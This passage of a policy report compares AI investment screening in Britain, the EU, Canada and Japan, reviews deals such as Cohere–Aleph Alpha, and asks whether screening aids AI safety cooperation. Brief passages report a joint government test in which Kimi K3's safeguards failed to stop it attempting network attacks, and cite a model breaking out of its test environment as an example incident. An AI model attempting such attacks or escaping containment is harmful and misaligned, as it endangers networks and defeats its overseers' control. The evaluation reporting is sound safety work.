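- more than 50%, which is enough to pass ordinary resolutions, such as the appointment of a director
- 75% or more, which is enough to pass special resolutions alone.

If a buyer skips this step, the purchase is void unless the government approves it retrospectively. The buyer can also be fined up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison.

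The government can also "call in" a deal for a full national security assessment when nobody had to notify it. For a stake of 25% or less, it generally needs a reasonable suspicion that the investor is gaining material influence over the company's policy. The sovereign wealth fund from the earlier example, with 3% of a lab and an observer at board meetings, would not have to notify the government. Ministers could call in the deal only if they suspected that the observer and the fund's other ties to the lab together gave it material influence. For many labs, an observer's seat alone is enough for CFIUS to review a small stake. British law is therefore weaker against a small shareholder who mainly wants to learn how a lab works.

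British officials first have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for review. The review can take another 30 working days, which officials can extend by 45, according to *UK FDI* by the law firm White & Case. A difficult case can therefore take about five months, or longer if the buyer agrees to more time.

The government can call in a deal up to five years after it closes, provided it acts within six months of learning of the deal. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer ignored a duty to notify. The power also covers deals completed since November 12, 2020, before the Act was in force. In November 2022 ministers used it to order Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, to sell at least 86% of a Welsh chip factory it had taken over in July 2021.

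### What counts as an AI company in Britain

The legal definition of AI is broad, but the list of uses that bring a company into the sector is short. Under the UK Government's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), AI is technology that enables a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. A company is in the sector if it researches AI, or develops or produces things that use it, for at least one of three purposes:

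- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security.

Another part of the UK Government's regulations limits the mandatory rules to companies that do this work in the United Kingdom. A foreign lab that only sells subscriptions to British customers is therefore not covered. If one American lab bought another that had a research subsidiary in London, however, the buyer might need British approval, even though CFIUS would have no foreign investor to review.

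Ministers wrote this definition before ChatGPT existed, and it does not list general-purpose chatbots. A frontier lab would still struggle to claim that it was outside the sector, because labs deliberately train models to find flaws in software and recognize objects in images, which two of the three purposes seem to cover. The definition has also caught companies that pose little risk, such as businesses that use ordinary AI tools internally.

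In July 2025 the UK government proposed to drop companies that use "off the shelf" AI internally and to add developers whose work creates or improves AI capabilities. Of the 25 respondents who commented on the AI sector, some still found the draft too broad, and some wanted a threshold based on computing power. In its March 2026 response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026), the government promised to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. It would exclude companies that only use licensed third-party systems, along with some routine modification and testing. The list of revisions did not include a computing threshold.

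The changes require new regulations, which the government planned to put before Parliament later in 2026. Until those take effect, the 2021 definition applies. A lab that trains its own frontier models would probably be in the sector under either definition. The changes matter more to a software company that adapts someone else's model, because it will need to know which modifications are routine.

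### Licenses, code and model weights

The Act also covers assets. These include land, which Magee mentions in *UK Government responds to NSIA Consultation*, and information and techniques with economic value, such as trade secrets, algorithms and source code. The government can call in a deal for review even if the buyer gains only a right to use the asset or to direct how someone else uses it. Buyers do not have to notify the government of asset deals, and most consumer purchases are exempt.

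The government first used the Act to block a deal in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. The deal involved no sale of shares, and the university would have kept its intellectual property. The technology, known as SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, puts a small processor beside each light sensor, so a chip can analyze an image where it captures it. This could let a robot or drone react quickly without sending every frame to a separate computer. Ministers considered that the technology could help build defense or other capabilities that might threaten national security.

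Model weights appear to fit the same category, since they are information with commercial value. Ministers could therefore call in for review a license that gave a foreign company a copy of a British lab's weights. CFIUS apparently has no such power over a sale of weights alone. British law can also cover an asset held abroad if someone uses it in connection with activities in the United Kingdom or to supply goods or services to people there.

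A lab could sign a license and transfer the weights the same afternoon without telling the government, so ministers might find out too late to stop the transfer. They could then prohibit further use or order the licensee to delete its copy, but other copies might already exist.

Although the Act reaches foreign transactions, Dechert reports that the government intends to focus on entities and assets in Britain. Ministers are therefore more likely to use the Act against a license that gives a Chinese company a Cambridge lab's training code than against a similar agreement between two companies in California.

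### What the latest British figures show

In the year to March 2026, the British government received 1,324 notifications, 15% more than in the previous year, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Of these, 1,135 were mandatory and 147 voluntary. The other 42 were retrospective, from buyers who had completed a deal without the approval they needed.

The British government took no further action on 95.6% of the acquisitions it reviewed, according to HSF Kramer (2026). It called in 54 notified deals and six others that it found through its own monitoring, according to the law firm Bristows. It issued nine final orders, which impose conditions or stop a deal, down from 17 a year earlier. Only one blocked an acquisition outright, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

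AI companies featured in only 7% of the call-ins, down from 21% the year before, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). Data infrastructure rose from 11% to 30%, which the firm suggests may reflect the government's interest in data centers. But 7% of the 60 call-ins is about four deals, so a handful of cases could reverse the pattern next year, and one deal can fall in several sectors. The figures therefore do not show that ministers have become less concerned about AI. A lab that runs its own data center now has reason to expect scrutiny of both its AI work and its data infrastructure.

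The UK government does not have to publish anything about an individual deal unless it makes a final order, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). An unconditional clearance can leave no public trace, as in the United States, so the public record shows little about which labs the government has examined.

### DeepMind and Graphcore

Google bought DeepMind, a London lab, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. At the time, ministers relied mainly on merger law to block purchases on security grounds. That law normally applied only if the target had a substantial turnover or the merging companies had a large share of a market, and DeepMind had hardly any revenue. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 does not cover the purchase, because it applies only to deals completed since November 2020.

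Google would very probably need approval to make the same purchase today, since a full takeover passes all three ownership levels. The only doubt is whether the DeepMind of 2014 would meet the AI definition. Its best-known work was a program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. Google's lawyers could say that the program's purpose was general learning, and that identifying objects was only a step toward it. Few buyers would rely on that argument, because the purchase would be void if they were wrong. The July 2025 proposal to cover developers who create or improve AI capabilities would have removed this doubt.

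Britain would still probably approve the deal, since it clears nearly all those it reviews and the United States is its closest intelligence partner. Ministers might require Google to keep some research in Britain, restrict access to certain systems or guarantee supply to the British government. They would have to justify each condition on national security grounds, so wanting to keep a promising company British would not be enough.

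That connection is easier to make now than it was in 2014. If an American company bought a British lab, the lab's future models could become subject to an order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026, even if the buyer had no hostile plans. Ministers could treat this as a risk to supply, although they might not want to say so publicly about an ally.

SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore, a Bristol company that designs AI chips, is an example of an investor from an allied country buying British AI technology. The Japanese investor announced the takeover in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million. The Act's computing hardware sector covers processor design, so SoftBank almost certainly needed approval from British ministers. The purchase would have been void without it, which implies that they cleared the deal. The public record does not show how long they took or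 what they asked.

Graphcore had raised about $700 million and struggled to compete with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Blocking its sale to a foreign buyer might have kept the company British but left it without enough money to develop its next product. Officials who review a foreign purchase of a young AI company have to compare it with the alternatives, which may include the company failing and its engineers leaving.

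### The new EU regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will require every member state to screen foreign investment from January 17, 2028. It entered into force on July 16, 2026, and will replace a 2019 regulation. According to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 26 of the 27 member states already had screening laws, and the law in Cyprus was due to take effect in April 2026. The larger change is a common list of sectors in which a foreign investor must get approval before completing a deal.

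AI is on the list, but only in part. The mandatory rules cover companies that research or develop technology for either of the following:

- general-purpose AI models suitable for space or defense applications, or systems based on them
- general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", or systems based on them.

The second category comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model can pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, the same figure the United States currently uses in its ban on investments in Chinese labs. The European Commission can also place models trained with less computation in this category. A frontier lab in the EU would therefore almost certainly need approval for a foreign investment that gave the investor real influence.

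The phrase "systems based on such models" could extend the rule much further. A Berlin start-up that builds an accounting assistant on an American lab's model may be developing such a system, even though it hasn't trained a frontier model itself. Britain plans to exclude companies that merely use licensed AI, but the EU text is less clear. National authorities will have to decide whether adding a thin layer of software to someone else's model is enough to bring a company under the rule.

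The regulation defines a foreign investor as anyone without the nationality of a member state, or any entity organized under the law of a non-EU country. This includes American, Canadian and British funds. An American company cannot avoid the rules by investing through an Irish subsidiary that it controls. Member states also may not discriminate between non-EU countries, so they cannot keep a list of favored nations as the United States does.

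Officials can still treat some investors as riskier than others. They can consider whether an investor is likely to pursue another state's policy goals or help develop its military, and whether the investor must share information for intelligence purposes without due process. A Chinese state company and an American pension fund should face the same procedure but may receive different decisions.

The regulation covers only investments that let the foreign investor participate effectively in the management or control of the company, so purely financial holdings are outside it. According to the preamble, an investor may gain this influence through contracts, "including leverage resulting from supplier relationships". A cloud company that bought a small stake in a European lab and supplied most of its computing power might therefore be covered, even without many votes. In the United States, Amazon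 and Google each own a stake in Anthropic and supply it with computing power.

The member state where the target company is located decides whether to allow the investment, because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. If a US company wanted to buy Mistral, the Paris AI lab, the French government would decide. Other member states could object on the grounds that their public services used Mistral's models, and the Commission could issue an opinion. France could still approve the purchase, but it would have to give these views "due consideration", meet the objectors if they asked, and explain any disagreement after its decision.

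The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* expects substantial differences between member states to remain. Leaving decisions to national governments has a clear advantage, since the French government knows more about a French lab's role in the country's defense than officials in Brussels do. But a lab's models can spread across the EU, while its home state receives most of the jobs and tax revenue from a foreign investment, so that state may accept a risk that falls mainly on its neighbors.

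The EU regulation gives investors more protection than Chinese law does. Screening authorities must hear the parties before they impose conditions or stop a deal, and the parties can challenge the decision in court. A state may prohibit an investment only if other measures cannot adequately address the risk. Conditions can include changes to voting rights, limits on access to sensitive technology, and a requirement to store specified data inside the EU.

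If a buyer fails to seek required approval, authorities must be able to review the deal for at least 24 months after completion. They must also have at least 15 months to review, on their own initiative, other deals covered by their national rules, and states may extend that period to five years. Mandatory approval does not apply to a new lab that a foreign company founds itself, although states may choose to screen such projects. The regulation does not cover licensing model weights without investing in a company, so national laws and export controls would have to deal with it.

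### Canada and Japan

Canada can review foreign investments of any size on national security grounds, including minority stakes and new businesses. Its guidelines list AI among the sensitive technologies. A separate economic review assesses whether a takeover would bring Canada a net benefit, but it applies only above a certain value. For 2025 the threshold was C$1.386 billion for most private investors from World Trade Organization members, and C$2.079 billion for those from trade partners such as the United States and the EU. An American buyer of a small Toronto lab might avoid the economic review but still face a security review.

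The Canadian government generally has 45 days after it receives a complete filing to start a security review. If an investor takes a minority stake that it did not have to report and chooses not to file, the government has five years to start one. Bill C-34, passed in 2024, also allows Canada to require advance filings for some minority stakes in sensitive businesses. This applies only if the investor could gain access to important assets or non-public technical information and also gains a right such as appointing a director. The American rules also consider access, but CFIUS can act on either element alone.

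Canada received 1,138 filings under its investment law in the year to March 2025, and parts of the 2024 reform had taken effect, according to a summary on Mondaq. Most filings were routine notices from across the economy, so the total does not measure how often officials examined AI companies.

Japan screens much smaller stakes. Since its 2020 reform, a foreign investor generally has to notify the government before acquiring 1% of a listed company in a designated sector, down from 10%. For an unlisted company, buying even one share can require notification. The designated sectors include much of the software industry, and the Ministry of Finance reviews investments together with the ministry responsible for the sector. An American venture fund buying new shares in an unlisted Tokyo lab would therefore need to check whether it must notify the government, however small its stake.

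In Japan, passive investors can often avoid the filing if they do not join the board or have a close associate join it, seek non-public technical information, or propose selling a sensitive business. The conditions are stricter in the most sensitive "core" sectors, and foreign state-owned investors generally need special approval to use an exemption. The result is similar to the American one, but Japan starts by covering nearly all investors and then exempts those who give up influence and access.

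### Recent deals involving Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha

In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral for about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. French law treats AI as a critical technology, but the economy ministry generally screens EU investors only when they gain control of a company or buy part of its business. ASML did neither, so on the published terms it did not need French approval. American funds own many ASML shares, but none of them controls the company, so it would not count as foreign under the new EU regulation either.

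A non-EU investor needs French approval if it takes more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted company in a sensitive sector. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report from CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site. One American fund could have bought the entire round, received at most about 14% of the company, and stayed below the French limit unless it already held a large stake or received extra votes. From 2028 the EU test of effective participation might cover such an investor if it also had a board seat, although states can still set their own voting thresholds.

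The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha raises different problems because it joins companies from two allied countries. Cohere is a Toronto lab that sells models to businesses and governments. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, Germany, once developed frontier models but now focuses on software that helps organizations use AI. They signed the merger agreement on September 16, 2026, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI*).

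The German economy ministry can review Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha because it can examine any purchase of 25% or more of a German company by a non-EU buyer, whatever the sector. Non-EU buyers must also get approval before acquiring 20% or more of the votes in a developer of certain AI products, such as tools for cyberattacks, targeted disinformation or surveillance. It is unclear whether Aleph Alpha's software meets that narrow description, and so whether Cohere has to file for approval.

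German officials would have reason to ask what happens to public bodies that chose Aleph Alpha because they wanted a domestic supplier. Cohere (2026) promised to invest in both Canada and Germany and to adopt governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty. The ministry could make such promises binding conditions, for example by requiring the company to keep German government data in Germany and to maintain its service if the Canadian headquarters changed policy.

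Canada also has a smaller investment to consider, from Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets. Schwarz will invest €500 million in the combined company and supply computing power through its cloud business, according to CFi.CN. At the roughly $20 billion valuation reported in April, the money would buy only about 3%. Canadian officials can review a stake that small, and the computing contract gives Schwarz more potential influence than the percentage suggests. G42, a shareholder in Cerebras, had a similar double role, but Schwarz is a private German company without G42's reported links to China.

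The merger could also leave Cohere ineligible for the American exemption. Germany is not an excepted state, so if Germans took more than a quarter of the board seats, Cohere would fail the 75% nationality condition, even if its headquarters stayed in Toronto.

### How the allied regimes compare

| | Trigger for an AI company | Allied investors | Completed deals | Assets and licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
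| **United Kingdom** | Approval above 25%, above 50% and at 75%; call-in for material influence | No exemption, and British buyers are covered too | Call-in for up to five years, or longer if the buyer ignored a duty to notify | Covered, including technology licenses |
| **EU regulation (from 2028)** | Approval for effective participation in a developer of certain general-purpose AI | No discrimination between non-EU countries | At least 24 months if the buyer skipped approval; 15 months to five years for other deals | Not covered without an investment in a company; national laws may go further |
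| **Canada** | Any stake or new business that could harm national security | No exemption from security review, but higher thresholds for economic review | Up to five years for unreported minority stakes | Covers part of a business, but probably not a license alone |
| **Japan (2020 reform)** | 1% of a listed company in a designated sector, or any share of an unlisted one | No exemption by country, but many passive investors are exempt | Mainly against investors who failed to notify or broke the conditions | Covers transfers of a business; export controls cover most technology transfers |

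For an American investor, the burden of screening depends on where a lab operates as well as where it is headquartered. A US fund that bought a majority of a Toronto lab with research subsidiaries in London and Paris might face reviews by three governments, each with its own deadlines. One could demand that the lab keep certain work in its territory while another wanted the same work moved to a more secure site. The EU regulation requires member states to coordinate when they review parts of the same transaction, but Britain and Canada are outside that system.

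The United States has encouraged its allies to screen foreign investment. To become an excepted foreign state, a country must have a robust screening process and coordinate with the United States on investment security. MLex, citing Dechert, reports that the United States and its allies are coordinating more closely. American officials wanted allied laws that could stop Chinese buyers from reaching sensitive technology through countries such as Britain and Canada, and those laws now also apply to American buyers.

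## Does screening help or hinder cooperation on AI safety?

Most cooperation on AI safety involves no purchase of shares, so screening law does not apply to it. Two governments can test the same model or warn each other about a dangerous failure while each bars the other's investors from investing in its labs. Screening can still affect cooperation indirectly, because it changes who profits from a lab and may make officials warier of giving foreigners access to its technology.

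### Which kinds of cooperation involve ownership

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which states pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. The 27 countries and the European Union that signed a ministerial statement on AI in Seoul in 2024 were coordinating, while the US and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they ran joint tests. Neither the statement nor the tests required anyone to own part of a lab.

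| Kind of cooperation | When screening law applies | What is more likely to get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | Never, if nobody invests | Trade secrets and classified findings |
| Joint evaluations | Only if a tester also invests in the lab | Access to the model, and export controls if foreign testers handle the weights |
| Incident reporting | Never, if nobody invests | Reluctance to admit failures, and the lack of an agreed definition of an incident |
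| Joint research | If the partners form a company, if one buys into the other or, in Britain, if one licenses technology to the other | Export controls and universities' security rules |
| Verifying an agreement | Only if someone buys into a company that does the checking | Fear of what inspectors might learn |
| Common ownership | Usually, unless the foreign stakes are small and passive | Screening itself |

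Governments already test models from rival countries without owning shares in the labs. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing lab Moonshot. They published their assessment a week after Moonshot released the model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

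The two allies collaborated without needing any agreement with China. Moonshot had released the model, so the testers could study it like other users. A lab that keeps its best model private can refuse to let them test it. The institutes also ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, which outsiders usually cannot do without the developer's help. This kind of work therefore depends heavily on whether developers are willing to cooperate and hardly at all on who their shareholders are.

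### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals work together on technical safety. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help one side catch up with the other, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to plant a hidden flaw. Some safety methods improve performance. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots both better behaved and more useful.

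"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations. A method for confirming how much computing power a lab used in a training run probably wouldn't help anyone build a better model, and protocols mostly record what all sides already know. Shared computing clusters, however, can train dangerous models as well as safe ones. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon can reveal what the testers know about such weapons.

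Verification has its own risks. Inspectors who visit a data center to count chips might also learn about its security systems, and a rival that helped design the checking software might hide a flaw in it that lets the rival cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying people who find flaws. They based their ranking on reasoning about each field, not on records of past leaks, and did not try to compare the benefits, but the ranking is still useful for deciding where to start.

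Rivals could even cooperate on the security problem that screening is meant to address, by developing common standards for protecting model weights without sharing the weights or the details of any lab's defenses. Countries already work together on encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret.

Screening law affects joint safety research mainly when researchers set up a company. An American professor who writes a paper with a colleague in Beijing may have to check export control and sanctions lists, but has no deal for CFIUS to review. If an American company and a Chinese lab formed a joint venture to build a model that monitors other models for dangerous behavior, US outbound rules could apply. The current rules might allow the venture if the model were small, perhaps with a report to the Treasury. The October 2026 proposal would ban it whatever the model's size or purpose,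 unless the Treasury granted an exemption. The proposal therefore threatens joint safety work more directly than anything in the CFIUS rules, although the partners could avoid the ban by publishing their research separately instead of forming a company.

### The case that screening helps

One argument that screening helps cooperation is that it keeps risky investors away from model weights, making them less likely to obtain a copy secretly. An agreement to restrict a dangerous model only works if the governments involved know who has a copy. If a foreign shareholder has secretly obtained the weights, the lab's own government can no longer promise that the model will stay switched off or that its safeguards will stay in place.

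Critics reply that a determined state can steal weights without buying shares. Screening also does not restrict access to weights that a lab publishes, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3. But a break-in is illegal and security staff look for it, while a shareholder with a contractual right to technical access can learn a great deal without arousing suspicion. Screening closes one route to the technology, though probably not the one that a hostile intelligence service would try first.

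Supporters also argue that screening limits how many governments are responsible for frontier AI. A deal between two governments involves one bilateral relationship, but a deal among five involves ten, and any of the five might hold it up. If several states owned large parts of the same lab, it might also be unclear which of them should be held responsible for an accident.

Screening matters less than this argument implies. A government can regulate any lab that operates in its territory, whoever owns the shares, so Emirati investment in a San Francisco lab does not make Abu Dhabi responsible for the lab's models. There are few frontier powers mainly because frontier development is so expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China hold about 90% of frontier computing power, and that the cost of keeping up with the leaders grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year.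 Screening might increase the number of frontier powers, because a rich state that cannot buy influence in an American lab has more reason to build its own. Few states could afford to, so this effect is probably small as well.

The channels between screening authorities are a more practical benefit. The 2018 US reform lets CFIUS share otherwise confidential deal information with allied governments for national security purposes, and the new EU regulation requires member states to exchange views on foreign investments. Officials who already know and trust their foreign counterparts may find it easier to pass on a warning about a lab. However, most of these officials are experts in companies and finance and would need specialists to judge whether a model is dangerous. The safety institutes have their own contacts, as the Kimi K3 test shows. The screening channels also connect allies with one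 another, but many of the hardest safety problems concern the United States and China.

The final argument is that a government that can block a lab's funding can demand better security or testing in return for approval. But US law ties the conditions in mitigation agreements to risks that arise from the investment, so they are a poor way to impose general safety duties. Governments have faster ways to do that. Within weeks of the June 2026 export order, Commerce obtained Anthropic's promise to look for security risks in its models, and no foreign investor was involved.

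### The case that screening hinders

Critics say that screening splits AI into separate camps, each with its own money and staff. China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus broke up one company that had crossed from one camp to the other, and American limits on funding Chinese labs discourage others. Both sides might lose work like that of the research laboratory Microsoft set up in Beijing in 1998, where a team introduced deep residual networks in 2015. This design made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and researchers around the world have used it since.

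The Beijing laboratory also shows why governments restrict such ties. Bucknall and colleagues point out that American ventures in China gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost, and the laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to found the Chinese AI company 01.AI. An American official could conclude from this history that the United States had trained its competitors. The case for sharing safety research is stronger, because a method for preventing accidents is worth more if every lab uses it, but researchers can publish such a method without working for the same employer.

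Screening may also discourage researchers from legal collaboration for fear of later trouble. The evidence up to 2022 does not show a collapse in collaboration. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it remained so after the United States tightened its screening law in 2018. American researchers still wrote most of their safety papers without any foreign co-author. The figures exclude 2023 and 2024, for which the data are incomplete, and predate the outbound investment rules that took effect in 2025, so they cannot show how researchers have responded to the latest restrictions.

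The most serious objection to screening is that it leads officials to see foreign involvement as a threat. As the Broadcom case suggested, they might then treat even a foreign shareholder's sensible request for more testing as an attempt to slow American research. They would have some reason for suspicion, because a rival state gains when an American lab slows down, and a sincere request is hard to tell from a tactical one. A foreign government with a serious safety concern would probably do better to raise it through diplomats than through a shareholder.

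Suspicion also does not rule out cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped arms control agreements move forward. The two countries had almost no investment in each other's industries and did not intend to allow any. They cooperated because both feared an accident or a war, and because each could check some of what the other told it. Labs and data centers are harder to monitor than nuclear explosions, but this history is strong evidence that rivals can work together on safety without shared ownership.

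### Would shared stakes calm the race?

If Chinese and American investors owned stakes in AI labs in each other's countries, investors in each country would lose money when the other's labs failed. Some critics of screening hope that this would make the two governments less willing to race recklessly or sabotage each other. This is a version of the old claim that trade and investment reduce the risk of war. Political scientists have tested that claim many times without reaching agreement.

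John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that, between 1950 and 1985, countries that traded heavily relative to the size of their economies had fewer military disputes with each other. A year earlier, Katherine Barbieri had found that pairs of countries with extensive economic ties had more disputes between 1870 and 1938, although the ties seemed to make no difference to whether the countries went to war. Barbieri also measured dependence differently, comparing the trade between two countries with each country's total trade rather than its national income.

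Research on investment is closer to the question of shares in labs. Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued in 2001 that capital ties reduce conflict by helping governments communicate. When a leader makes a threat, investors may take their money out. A leader who keeps it up despite that cost shows that the threat is serious, so the other side can back down without a fight. Their evidence supported a link between capital ties and peace.

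This mechanism works only if the investments are large enough that losing them would hurt. A fund's 3% non-voting stake in a lab would send a weak signal compared with the trade and military pressure that the United States and China already put on each other. If both governments believe that leadership in AI will decide their military position, neither is likely to give it up to protect investment returns.

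Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argues that expectations about future trade matter more than its current level. A country that depends on foreign goods may stay peaceful while it expects to keep getting them, but turn aggressive if it expects to lose them. By this reasoning, cutting an existing tie can be more dangerous than never having had one. Cutting off advanced chips, which Chinese labs want and struggle to replace, is much riskier than cutting off American venture capital, which many of them can do without.

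Shared ownership might also weaken competition between the companies themselves, because an investor with stakes in two rivals gains little when they spend heavily to beat each other. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that air fares were higher on US routes where the same large investors owned shares in competing airlines, although other economists dispute the result. MGX already owns shares in three competing American labs, but it has too little say in them to slow their race to release better models.

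None of these studies covered AI, and military disputes are a different problem from labs that skimp on testing. The studies give some support to the view that broad economic ties between the United States and China are worth keeping, but much less to the view that cross-ownership of labs would make either country more careful.

### US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China have tightened their limits on AI investment and expanded their safety talks in the same year. China ordered Meta to give up Manus in late April 2026, shortly before President Trump visited Beijing. Geopolitechs noted that the two countries had already promised to create a joint "investment board". At the May summit, their leaders agreed to set up that board and a board of trade.

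US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is to chair the Board of Investment. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, supply chain analyst Cory Combs quotes him as saying that the board will "make sure that these [non-sensitive] investments don't get referred to CFIUS". Combs considers AI obviously sensitive, so the board is unlikely to open American labs to Chinese buyers, though it might make deals in other industries more predictable. The trade board, which deals with tariffs, held its first meeting by video on November 13, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026).

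Safety talks grew partly out of concern about Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials were at first skeptical of the model, then began to worry that American companies would have such tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed. That worry gave China a reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication, even though it had no stake in Anthropic and little prospect of getting one.

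On September 20 Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the United States kept chip export controls out of the discussion. In China's account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the exchange was part of wider consultations on economic and trade issues. Within a week the two governments had agreed to create the alert channel and a regular dialogue on AI. Both published nearly the same text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where China wrote "AI". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety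 channel* (2026).

Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same article, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

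So investment limits and chip controls did not prevent the talks, though the talks might have gone further without them. The agreements so far are also modest. The governments have not said publicly who will staff the alert channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A common definition of an "AI incident", which Bucknall and colleagues recommend, would help. Without one, an American official might report a model that broke out of its test environment while a Chinese official considered the same event routine.

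Bessent chairs CFIUS as Treasury Secretary, is to chair the investment board, and has led the American side on AI incidents. He can keep a dispute over a deal from cutting off safety warnings. He could also be tempted to trade concessions in one area for concessions in another, for example by delaying a safety exchange until China made a concession on tariffs. Separate staff for the alert channel, with orders to keep it open during trade disputes, would reduce that temptation.

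### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to conclude during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
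- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is about who owns a lab, so a state could sign the compact and keep all its screening laws. Britain itself screens foreign purchases of AI companies while offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

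Screening could become relevant to the third guardrail if private companies did the checking. A firm that tested models for several labs would know the weaknesses of all of them, and a foreign buyer could acquire that knowledge by buying the firm, so governments would have good reason to review the purchase. They would also have to decide whether a foreign expert could count as independent, and whether that person could see enough of a lab's work to judge it usefully.

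The larger obstacle is political. In September 2026 the G20 agreed on *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth. Members backed the American preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), but still disagreed about oversight and safety. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs support from both the United States and China. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The standards will be easier to assess than the guardrails, which are broad enough for governments to endorse without changing much.

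### Export controls and secrecy

Export controls probably matter more than screening for most safety cooperation, because they can apply when nobody is investing. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cut off everyone abroad, including allied governments and businesses. On its face the order covered any foreign person, so British officials who wanted to test the models would have needed permission. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. No CFIUS decision about a lab has had a comparable effect.

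Chip controls also put more strain on relations with China. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, warns that each new control invites retaliation and that the damage spreads to companies and allies. He suggests that Washington consider letting China benefit from advanced models for defensive purposes, such as protecting critical infrastructure. But a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers. The United States could share a list of flaws without sharing the model, but Chinese intelligence services could then use the list against American systems that still had those flaws.

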